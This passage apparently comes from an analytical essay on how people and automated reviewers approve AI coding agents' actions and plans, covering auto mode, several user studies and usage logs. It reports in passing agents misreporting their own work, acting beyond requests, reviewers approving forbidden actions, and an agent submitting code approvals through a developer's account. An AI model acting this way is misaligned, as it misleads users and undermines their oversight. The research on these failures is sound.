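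Anthropic has since added facts that software can look up, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Users can also add personal rules. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories from Anthropic, an engineering manager at Garner Health says he configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages because he doesn't like the agent to act for him when he is communicating with another person. This rule puts a real preference in writing, but it is crude because it also stops messages he would have been happy to let the agent send.

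Settings work well for places and categories, which stay the same across tasks, but poorly for one-off facts such as Ruth's six o'clock pick-up.

The missing facts matter a good deal in practice. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found that auto mode let through most out-of-scope actions on requests whose limits they had deliberately left unclear. They attribute this result to a workload different from Anthropic's. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same 128 tasks to study why reviewers miss such actions. In one task, the user asks an agent to delete outdated experiment files and gives a range of ticket numbers. The answer key permits deleting only this user's own files, but the request doesn't say so, and the reviewer approved deleting someone else's.

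Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code together proposed 143 actions that broke rules in the answer key. For 132 of them, the broken rule appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then resubmitted the same actions under different conditions, including review by a stronger model from the same company. The stronger model did not help Codex or Qwen Code. It seemed to help Claude Code, but only because it refused to give verdicts and the software treats a refusal as a block.

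More information about the files and jobs didn't help either. Across nine models, reviewers missed 58% of the forbidden actions with the usual inputs and 59% when they also received the results of earlier commands and details such as each file's owner. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague helps only if someone has said that colleagues' files are off limits.

Finally, Yang and colleagues added a statement to each request saying which objects the agent could change.

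| Product | Forbidden actions missed, original request | Missed, with limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Blocked, with limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error at once, which better instructions to the reviewer had not done in Anthropic's tests. It also made the extra information useful. Across the nine models, the miss rate fell to 9% with the statement alone and to 2% when reviewers also received the results of earlier commands. In one run, however, Codex's reviewer still approved 16 forbidden actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, nearly always on the ground that the damage would be limited or reversible.

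These results fit the argument from identical records. The answer key represents one possible requester. Another might have wanted everybody's old files deleted, and the reviewer would then have been right to approve the plan. A "miss" is therefore often a wrong guess about which requester the benchmark's designers had in mind. The experiment took the added statements from the answer key, so they were always complete and accurate. Yang and colleagues did not test whether real users would write such statements, or how an agent might obtain them.

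### Predicting a particular person's answer

If users won't write everything down, a model might work out their preferences from a short description or from past decisions. Researchers have tested this mainly on requests to share personal data.

Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, collected 14,682 decisions from 307 people about whether to give phone apps access to things such as their location or contacts. Each person also wrote a short statement of their privacy preferences. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, matched the individual's decision 66.5% of the time without the statement and 70.4% with it. The effect varied widely between people, with agreement rising by 55 percentage points for one person and falling by 33 for another. Statements seemed to help most when people held a strong view and acted on it, for example by granting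 every request. They reduced agreement when people's decisions contradicted what they had written, a problem that a more capable model could not easily fix.

Groschupp and colleagues also showed people some of the model's decisions, with its reasons. In 49% of the 611 cases where a person and the model had disagreed about allowing access, the person now agreed with the model. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether people's first answers were a poor guide to what they wanted or the model's explanations were persuasive.

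A person's past decisions predict what they will approve better than a description of the person does. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked people what data an assistant could share during everyday tasks such as travel and shopping. Their system predicted each person's answers from that person's other answers and from those of similar people. When it had no earlier answers from a person, only background such as age, education and concern about privacy, it was right 66.9% of the time, slightly less than the 69% it would have scored by always predicting yes. Accuracy rose to 77.7% with answers from one to four earlier tasks, and to 85.1% with the full history of four to sixteen tasks.

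If a reviewer could predict plan approvals that well, it would earn about 5.9 in the worked example of Ruth's flight, and Ruth would have to read more than 65% of her prompts to do better. But Wu and colleagues kept only answers of "always share" or "never share", which favours people with settled preferences. Their system did badly when a person's choices varied. It got only 49% of decisions right for one participant, who shared data freely for travel and health but tended to refuse for shopping and finance.

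Accuracy also rises when a reviewer leaves doubtful cases to the user. Wu and colleagues' system was right 94.4% of the time on the quarter of requests where it was most confident. But models seem poor at recognising for themselves when a person's past judgments are insufficient to decide a new request. In *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, Flemings, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave models 60 past judgments from each of 500 people and asked them to judge ten new requests per person. GPT-5 could answer "undetermined" but did so for only 79 of the 5,000 requests.

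Flemings and colleagues built ARIEL, which decides a request itself only when an earlier judgment by the user logically settles it. For instance, someone who gave a bank her full social security number to open an account would presumably give it part of the number for the same purpose. With GPT-5, ARIEL sent 1,190 of the 5,000 requests back to the user, and these were the harder ones. When GPT-5 had to judge every request, its F1 score for approvals was 60 on this group and 86 on the rest. A score of 100 would mean it found all the requests a person would approve and no others.

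*DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing plan approval. For five weeks, 19 computer science researchers put questions to an agent that writes reports from scientific papers. Before each report, they saw a list of proposed steps, such as adding a section on datasets, and ticked the ones they wanted. GPT-5 then predicted their ticks. On a scale where random guessing scores about 0.50 and perfect prediction scores 1, it scored 0.61 when given examples from all the researchers and 0.68 when given the same researcher's past choices. It scored only 0.60 when given five rules that the researcher had written to describe an ideal system.

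Five months later, 18 of the researchers chose again for four of their old questions. Their new choices predicted their old ones with a score of 0.67, about the same as GPT-5's 0.66. Some of them now had a different purpose for the same question. One had wanted a report on fall detection to open with definitions, which suited the intended audience, but later rejected the definitions because the researcher already knew what a fall was.

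Balepur and colleagues conclude that such shifts limit prediction. An agent could probably predict better than their comparison suggests, because it could ask about the audience on the day instead of inferring it from choices made months earlier. GPT-5 also did poorly with some researchers whose choices hardly changed, so part of the shortfall came from the model.

It is less clear whether explanations of past choices improve predictions. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports gains of up to 9.9 percentage points in simulating individual evaluators, and the evaluators' explanations contributed most. In Balepur and colleagues' test, adding past explanations made almost no difference.

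Tests with simulated people can make personalisation look easier than it is. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur et al., 2026), model judges given synthetic users' papers preferred personalised suggestions to generic ones more than 90% of the time. But real researchers accepted 68% of the suggestions based on their own papers and 82% of the generic ones.

### The case for automated review as the default

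Anthropic compares auto mode with how people actually use permission prompts, which it believes many people approve by reflex. It reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, including in a comparison with 1,053 paid testers.

Supporters also value uninterrupted work. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck that he had started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests waiting in the morning. "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time," he said. At Anthropic's business customers that have adopted auto mode, developers who use it complete about 25% more pull requests, although they may have been more productive anyway.

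Automated review has spread quickly as a default. After the August 2026 change on several paid plans, Anthropic announced in October that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of those plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. The October announcement extends the reviewer to apps not covered by Anthropic's published data, which come only from Claude Code.

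Some enthusiastic users still make certain decisions themselves. The Nuro engineer switches auto mode off when the agent reviews colleagues' code on his behalf, and a cloud engineer at Gusto, a business software company, checks each action himself when he works on live systems. Anthropic also recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic's comparison with human testers used clearly dangerous commands, which a stranger could recognise as well as the user could. It doesn't show who would do better with a plan that is wrong for only one requester.

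## Experiments on whether people notice a bad action or plan

People approve bad plans for different reasons. Some don't read what is on the screen. Some read it, have a doubt, and trust the agent anyway. Others check carefully but find nothing that would expose the error. Many experiments can't tell these cases apart because they record only a yes or a no.

### One dangerous command

To compare auto mode with human approvers, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment built for the study and answered permission prompts as they went. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

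Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode's reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands the reviewer let through (about 5%), so adding a human to the reviewer would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Their technical knowledge can't have declined during a session, so the drop suggests that they paid less attention or trusted the agent more. Habituation and approval fatigue would both cause this, and so would a reasonable inference that after fifty harmless requests the next one will be harmless too. Anthropic does not report whether the timing of the dangerous command was randomized. If it wasn't, the lower refusal rate late in a session may partly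 reflect a larger share of people who approve quickly, since they reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

These rates are low enough that prompting may not be worthwhile. In the example of Ruth's flight, prompts were worth the interruption only if she read more than about 17% of them. If the share of dangerous commands that testers refused approximates the share of prompts they read, they were close to that threshold at the start of a session and well below it by the end.

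Anthropic also does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. A tester who refused every command would have caught all the dangerous ones, so a full comparison needs this rate too.

The testers' situation could have made them either more or less careful than usual. They weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a folder was deleted. A chart from Anthropic describes them as paid developers, and people paid for a session may mainly want to finish it. But they also knew someone was watching, which tends to make people more careful.

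A stranger could have judged these commands as well as the user, so the study measures whether people notice dangers that anyone could recognise. The testers had no private preferences at stake. A developer working on her own files might recognise a folder's name and stop a deletion that looks routine to a stranger. She might also click past it, as the testers clicked past more dangerous commands.

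### Plans that look equally good

A plan gives the approver more to work with than a permission prompt, which takes a second to read. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people, recruited online, who worked with an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulation where no money moved. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model far weaker than current ones. It wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action. One group could edit the plan before the agent acted, another could approve or correct each action as it came up, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. The study asked everyone whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

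He and colleagues picked three tasks where the agent's plan was flawed and three where it was sound. They scored each plan from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning it covered all the requirements in full detail. The trust figures below combine the two groups that couldn't edit the plan.

| Task | Agent's plan | People who trusted it | Score as written | Average score when people could edit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
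| Exchange currency | Flawed | 84% | 2 | 2.3–2.4 |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 84% | 3 | 2.9 |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 94% | 3 | 2.7–2.9 |
| Set alarms | Sound | 95% | 5 | 4.3–4.8 |
| Book return flights | Sound | 86% | 5 | 4.6–4.8 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 5 | 4.6–4.7 |

Averaged over three tasks each, people trusted the flawed plans and the sound plans equally often, 87% of the time, so their trust did not indicate which plans were sound.

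He and colleagues attribute this to the plans' plausibility. All six plans had the same orderly layout and covered most of the request. "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement," one participant wrote. Another found planning hard and mostly left the default plans alone because "they looked fine".

The flaws were also unusual, because both plans read well as English but went wrong when the software interpreted them. In the currency task, the plan put buying euros and selling dollars under one main step. The software turned each main step into a single action, so the second exchange never happened. The repair plan ended with a step to notify the user, but the agent had no suitable action for this and submitted the repair request a second time. To spot the flaws, participants had to remember from the tutorial how the software would interpret each step, so missing knowledge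 may explain as much of their misplaced trust as gullibility does.

Editing clearly improved only the currency plan. Some participants split its crowded step in two, and the share of correct results rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. Most people who could have fixed the plan still didn't. Editing made no clear difference to the credit card plan and made the repair plan slightly worse.

Letting people edit also damaged all three sound plans. The alarm task had the largest drop, with correct results falling from 89–95% to 75–82%. Part of the damage comes from the test's design, because a plan that already scores 5 can only stay the same or get worse. The screen may also have encouraged needless changes. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, and they used the delete-step button more than twice as often as the add-step button. The study by He and colleagues excluded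 four participants who had produced low-quality plans on more than three tasks, which probably makes editing look a little safer than it was.

The participants in this study had the same task description as the agent, so their edits could help only if they understood the agent's software better than the agent did. In contrast, if Ruth changes a plan to say "home by six", she gives the agent a fact it lacked. The damage to sound plans is therefore evidence against asking people to edit plans when they have no extra information, but weaker evidence against letting requesters edit.

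Checking the actions one by one helped in one task, a trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could correct each action, 22–23% of the trips came out right, compared with 3–6% when they couldn't. More than three-quarters still came out wrong, even though people could compare the itinerary with the request.

Taking part in planning also made the work feel more demanding and left people less confident in the plan, but their trust did not match the plan's quality any better. Participants had a small incentive to do well, a £0.05 bonus for every high-quality plan and correct result.

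### Checks that could not expose the error

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded in detail what 36 people did while using a coding agent to write six short Python functions, which a yes-or-no question about trust can't show. A brief listed every requirement. Participants could read and edit the agent's code, run it on their own inputs and ask the agent questions. Before handing in a function, they had to run a set of automatic checks, which the instructions warned covered only basic functionality.

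The researchers controlled the code the agent produced for each participant's six tasks. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made the checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, an error that broke one of the listed requirements but passed the checks. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result (39%).

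One task was to add up each member's charges and refunds, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the example from the brief nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues followed each attempt through the steps that finding such an error requires. The 43 failures ended at these points:

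| How far the participant got | Failures |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In 37 of the 43 failures, people did more than the study required, but in 34 they never produced anything that could have exposed the defect. They needed to think of a way the code might be wrong and then test for it, because the screen showed a passing check and studying it more closely wouldn't have helped.

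Missing evidence and misplaced trust are hard to distinguish here, because people stop looking for evidence once they trust what they have. One participant ran the tests and the required checks and reported that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle unusual cases, which left the agent to decide what those cases were. A third noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether capital letters mattered, checked this, and found the error.

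After 79% of the failures, participants rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking an approver "Are you sure?" would have caught few failures. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness almost a full point higher, on average, for the one they caught.

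People spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. Some of the difference must be the time it took to make the repair, so it doesn't prove that checking more slowly works better. The difference in time spent without typing is more telling. It was 62% of the time in successful attempts and 43% in failed ones, which is consistent with people stopping to read and think. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish successful attempts from failed ones.

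Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. About 92% made extra checks in the first round and 91% in the second, but in the second round they aimed the checks better and interpreted the results better. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

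A visible failure seemed to make people more attentive, but only briefly. When a silent defect came straight after a task that had failed its checks, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed one of 11. Only six people supplied those 11 cases, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Some defects were also much harder to catch than others. Participants caught the refund error in 75% of attempts, but an error that merged back-to-back classes in only 8%.

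The tasks were short, and one participant admitted to trying less hard because the tasks felt unimportant. The brief contained everything needed to judge the code, so a skilled third party could also have judged it. Still, the pattern of failure applies easily to Ruth's flight. The 19:10 flight passes the general check of comparing the plan with her request, and only thinking about Thursday evening would expose the problem.

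### Following the machine's suggestion

None of these experiments compares a bad suggestion from a machine with a good one on the same sort of judgment, which is the usual way to measure automation bias. Medical researchers have made this comparison with experts.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on a standard scale for breast imaging. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had made the suggestions, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists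 rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly.

These radiologists had the image in front of them and the training to interpret it, so missing evidence can't explain much of the fall. They seem to have given the supposed AI's advice more weight than their own reading. The review cautions against applying the figures to clinical practice, since the experiment measured reactions to advice that the radiologists only thought came from a machine.

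AI advice can also mislead doctors who are free to ignore it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run from June to August 2025, of physicians from several institutions in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI before working through six invented cases, consulting ChatGPT if they wished. One group received error-free recommendations, while the researchers inserted serious errors into some of the other group's. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The course evidently didn't make them immune, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

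A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, suggests that part of the loss was avoidable. Among 72 physicians trained in AI, those who were also shown cues about the recommendations' likely accuracy scored 7.6 percentage points higher. However, the cues came from other AI models. Such models could rate a diagnosis, but they would have no more information about Ruth's evening than her agent has.

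Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI's recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view. People approving a plan normally see it before forming their own view too. Ruth sees the 19:10 before she has thought about when she wants to come home, and it may look reasonable simply because it is already on the screen.

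The largest of these experiments, which the International AI Safety Report 2026 cites in discussing automation bias, found a weaker and more mixed effect. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with one suggested figure. The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong, and four of the remaining seven were wrong. Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and half could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%.

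Participants rejected fewer suggestions when rejecting one required extra typing. The effect was small and not wholly harmful, though the abstract presents it as lower engagement. These participants let more errors through but also "corrected" fewer figures that were right. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who could reject without typing, and accuracy didn't differ in a fuller statistical model. Plan approval has a similar imbalance, since approving takes one click while a useful rejection requires an explanation.

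Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference. The result for the suggestions seems to conflict with Dissanayake and colleagues, who found that people were briefly vigilant after a failure. But their participants saw a failed check with an explanation. Beck and colleagues' participants could learn from the early errors only by noticing them.

A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered survey questions about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views later accepted more wrong figures. Misplaced trust could explain this, but Beck and colleagues measured attitudes and didn't change them, so something else about these people may be responsible.

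The type of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of simple slips such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of errors that broke one of the rules for what counted as a valid figure, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. This doesn't look like carelessness, because people spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it rightly or wrongly. They seem to have read the rules and the table without seeing how the rules applied to it. Since everyone received a suggestion, the experiment can't show how many of these mistakes they would have made without one.

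Laboratory studies may exaggerate the bias if their participants have no stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Those four all used experts on tasks suited to their work, and the other studies that did so found much weaker evidence of the bias. The radiologists don't fit this pattern, since reading mammograms is their job. A requester resembles these experts in that she knows her own plans better than anyone else does, but unlike a radiologist she has no training in checking an agent's work.

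### Whose wishes decided the right answer

None of these experiments had people judge a plan against their own real wishes. The commands in Anthropic's study were dangerous for anyone, and in the other studies the researchers or outside experts decided beforehand what counted as correct.

The flight task in *Plan-Then-Execute* is close to Ruth's situation, but its participants lacked the context a real requester would have. The participant's request mentions an important meeting next Wednesday and asks for a morning flight from London to Amsterdam tomorrow, returning tomorrow night. If tomorrow isn't Wednesday, the trip misses the meeting. A real traveller would know whether the date was a mistake, but the participants couldn't, because there was no meeting. *Plan-Then-Execute* counted a booking for tomorrow as correct. The plan also tells the agent to select "a suitable" flight each way.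 Whether the plan works for Ruth depends on which flights count as suitable, but participants who weren't going to Amsterdam had no reason to prefer one evening flight to another.

The researchers in Balepur and colleagues' five-week test had real preferences about the steps they chose for their own reports. But they were picking from a list of options, and nobody added a bad step to see whether they would notice it. Their choices show what they wanted, but don't show how well they would have objected to a finished plan that conflicted with it.

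Real preferences could shift the results either way. Ruth might do better than a paid tester because she has more to lose and already knows when her son's club closes, whereas the testers had to learn a rule about what counts as a valid figure. But people in these experiments did best when the error was visible in what they were comparing. They did worst when they had to supply something themselves, such as a test case or the application of a rule, and a requester always has to supply an unstated preference.

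To test this directly, researchers could ask people about their commitments and tastes a week or more in advance, as Beck and colleagues did with attitudes to AI, so that the questions were less likely to act as reminders. An agent would later show each person a plan for something they really wanted done. The plan would conflict with an earlier answer for some people but not for others who had made the same request. The second group is needed because people also reject plans for unrelated reasons. If both groups refused equally often, the requesters' private knowledge would not have helped them reject the conflicting plans.

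## Logs, interviews and incidents from real use

People who give an agent their own work have real wishes about the result, unlike most participants in those experiments. Product logs record how these people respond to the agent's plans, but a log entry contains little more than the click. Researchers have to look for the reasons elsewhere, such as in what the person typed next or later told an interviewer.

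### What a 97% approval rate can hide

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic says most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but it sees such a high rate as a sign that many users approve them by reflex.

The refusal rate alone can't show whether an approver is careful. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 prompts should be refused. A careful approver refuses all 20 and, out of caution, 1% of the good ones. A careless approver refuses only 13.6% of the bad ones, the share that testers refused in Anthropic's experiment, and 2.7% of the good ones, perhaps because some harmless commands look odd. Both approvers refuse about 3% of all prompts.

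| Per 1,000 prompts | Careful approver | Careless approver |
|---|---|---|
| Bad prompts refused (of 20) | 20 | about 3 |
| Good prompts refused (of 980) | about 10 | about 26 |
| Approval rate | 97.0% | 97.1% |
| Bad prompts approved | 0 | about 17 |

The approval rate would be more informative if someone had measured what share of prompts deserve a refusal. If 100 in 1,000 did, a user who approved 97% of the 1,000 must have approved at least 70 of those 100. Anthropic has not published that share. Measuring it for preference-dependent failures would require asking users what they had wanted.

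The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. Users may have become less attentive, the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, or the people who refused most often may have switched to auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March.

Some recorded approvals come from an agent rather than a person. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a financial technology startup that required an approval before merging new code into the main version of its product. On 71 of these merges, a coding agent had submitted the approval through a developer's account, and the platform recorded it the same way it would have recorded the developer's own. The company kept no other record of who had decided what.

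### Why people reject two plans in five

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, about thirteen times the rate at which they refuse permission prompts. Anthropic cites this as evidence that people review plans more carefully. That may well be true, but several other differences between plans and prompts would also raise the rejection rate for plans.

A plan is more likely than a permission prompt to involve something the requester cares about. Almost any developer would approve a prompt to run a project's tests. A plan to build a login page might use passwords or an outside service such as Google, and the developer's answer depends on which she wants. Likewise, Ruth might object to the return time in her plan, which the payment prompt doesn't show.

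Plan approval also combines many decisions into one answer. If a user objects to 3% of individual steps, and her objections are independent, she would object to at least one step in about 39% of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶), even if she reviews them no more attentively than single prompts.

Rejecting a plan is also an easy way to change it. Wang and colleagues surveyed approval designs and found that products differ in the responses they allow. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers offer three choices (approve, edit or reject), while the coding agent Devin lets users attach comments to a plan. Claude Code users can send a plan back with comments, and Anthropic does not report whether it counts this as a rejection. If it does, the 39% includes people who liked the plan but wanted a different library.

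Plans also appear less often than prompts, so users have less chance to become habituated to them. Many users see a plan because they switched on plan mode, which suggests they already meant to review one.

The 39% is hard to compare with the result in *Plan-Then-Execute*, where people with no stake in the tasks trusted flawed plans 87% of the time, because the agents, tasks and questions all differed. Requesters do seem readier to say no when the work is their own, but rejection and approval rates alone don't show whether people judged the plans well. Anthropic could learn more by comparing each rejected plan with the version the user later approved. If the two were nearly identical, the rejection achieved little, but if the later version contained a requirement that appeared nowhere before, seeing the first plan had prompted the user to state a new preference.

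### Permission given in advance

Many users avoid prompts by approving whole categories of action. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written at least one rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command. Another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad, since a Python script can also delete files. Among all users, 62% had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

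The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that remain. If the rules mostly remove prompts for routine commands, a larger share of the remaining prompts should be for doubtful ones, which makes 97% a little more worrying. But a rule that allows all Python scripts also removes prompts for dangerous commands, so the share could rise or fall.

A broad rule is also weak evidence of what the user who wrote it wants. Anthropic observes that many users set up such rules for convenience. In auto mode, it suspends the broadest ones, which would otherwise let the riskiest commands skip the reviewer.

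### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared how often manual approval and auto mode let serious harm through. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how much harm the agent did and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for it. A harm score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

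Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm at least that severe that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety system flags. Suppose that 6 of every 1,000 sessions in each mode contain serious unrequested harm, and that the system flags all six. If it flags 95 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 250 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though harm is equally common in both modes. Different flagging rates could also make a gap look smaller than it is. Anthropic doesn't report what share of sessions it flagged in each mode.

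The people in the two groups may also have differed, since most customers at that time had to choose auto mode. Customers who agree to share their data may not resemble those who refuse, and Anthropic doesn't report checking the model's grades against human ones. It also doesn't separate harmful actions that a user approved at a prompt from those that the user's own rules allowed, so manual approval could have failed because people clicked without reading or because no prompt appeared.

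Even a perfect version of this comparison would leave out most failures that depend on the requester's preferences, because the grader looked for damage that a stranger could recognise. A session in which an agent competently built the wrong feature would score close to zero for harm.

### Stepping in while the agent works

People can supervise an agent by interrupting it as well as by approving its actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is stopped.

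Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Part of the rise in interruptions probably comes from the switch itself, because users who turn off approval prompts can no longer object at the next prompt and have to interrupt the agent if they want to object before it stops.

The comparison also mixes different people. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have worked differently from the start, and Anthropic notes that they may also take on harder tasks.

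Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5% the user was changing the requirements.

The agent can also stop on its own. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. When it stopped, it did so to offer a choice between approaches 35% of the time and to clarify a vague request 13% of the time. These stops, nearly half the total, could in principle reveal a preference the user hadn't stated. Most of the other common reasons were practical, such as gathering test results or asking for a missing password. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong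 moments or ask needless questions.

In an independent study, *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Baumann and colleagues call the low rate of questions surprising, given Anthropic's results. The two studies cover different users and months, and they may define a question differently, but together they give little reason to assume that an agent will ask when it matters.

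Users objected far more often after seeing the result. In the open-source sessions, they followed about 46% of prompts with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. The 97% approval rate comes from different people, and many of the complaints concern bugs that no approver could have foreseen. Still, the contrast fits the idea that people often discover or remember what they want when they see a result.

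Users may also keep an agent's work without examining it. In sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the committed code, users kept 65% of what it produced, compared with 56% in sessions where they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher rate could reflect better work or less scrutiny. Code from the sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything introduced about three times as many security flaws per line, which suggests that less scrutiny was at least part of the reason, though the projects may also have differed.

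### What users object to

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied what such objections are about. They used 20,574 sessions, of which 14,789 had been saved by developers in public code repositories and 5,785 came from an earlier release of the *SWE-chat* data. A language model picked out episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or complained, and a second pass discarded almost half because the conversation didn't support the claim, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

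| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule the developer had stated | 38% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | Built endless scrolling instead of numbered pages |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | Announced that a feature worked when it still failed |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | Broke something that had worked before |
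| Misdiagnosed the project | 12% | Blamed stored data for an error in one file |
| Went beyond the request | 10% | Took a question as permission to change code |
| Bungled a command | 3% | Used the wrong file path |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can belong to several categories.

Reviewers can detect the largest category without private knowledge. If a developer has written "change only this column", anyone who reads the conversation can see that a full migration breaks that instruction. Better third-party review could therefore prevent much of what users complain about.

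In the scrolling example, by contrast, the developer had asked for pagination, which can mean either design, and the agent chose the one she didn't want. Tang and colleagues found that the developer's request had a consequential gap like this in 44% of the misread-intent episodes, or about 12% of all episodes. These cases are the most similar to Ruth's flight.

That 12% is rough. The model that assigned causes agreed with the experts' final labels 72% of the time, and the experts had agreed with each other on only 65% before they settled their differences. The agent might also have been able to fill some of the gaps by reading the project.

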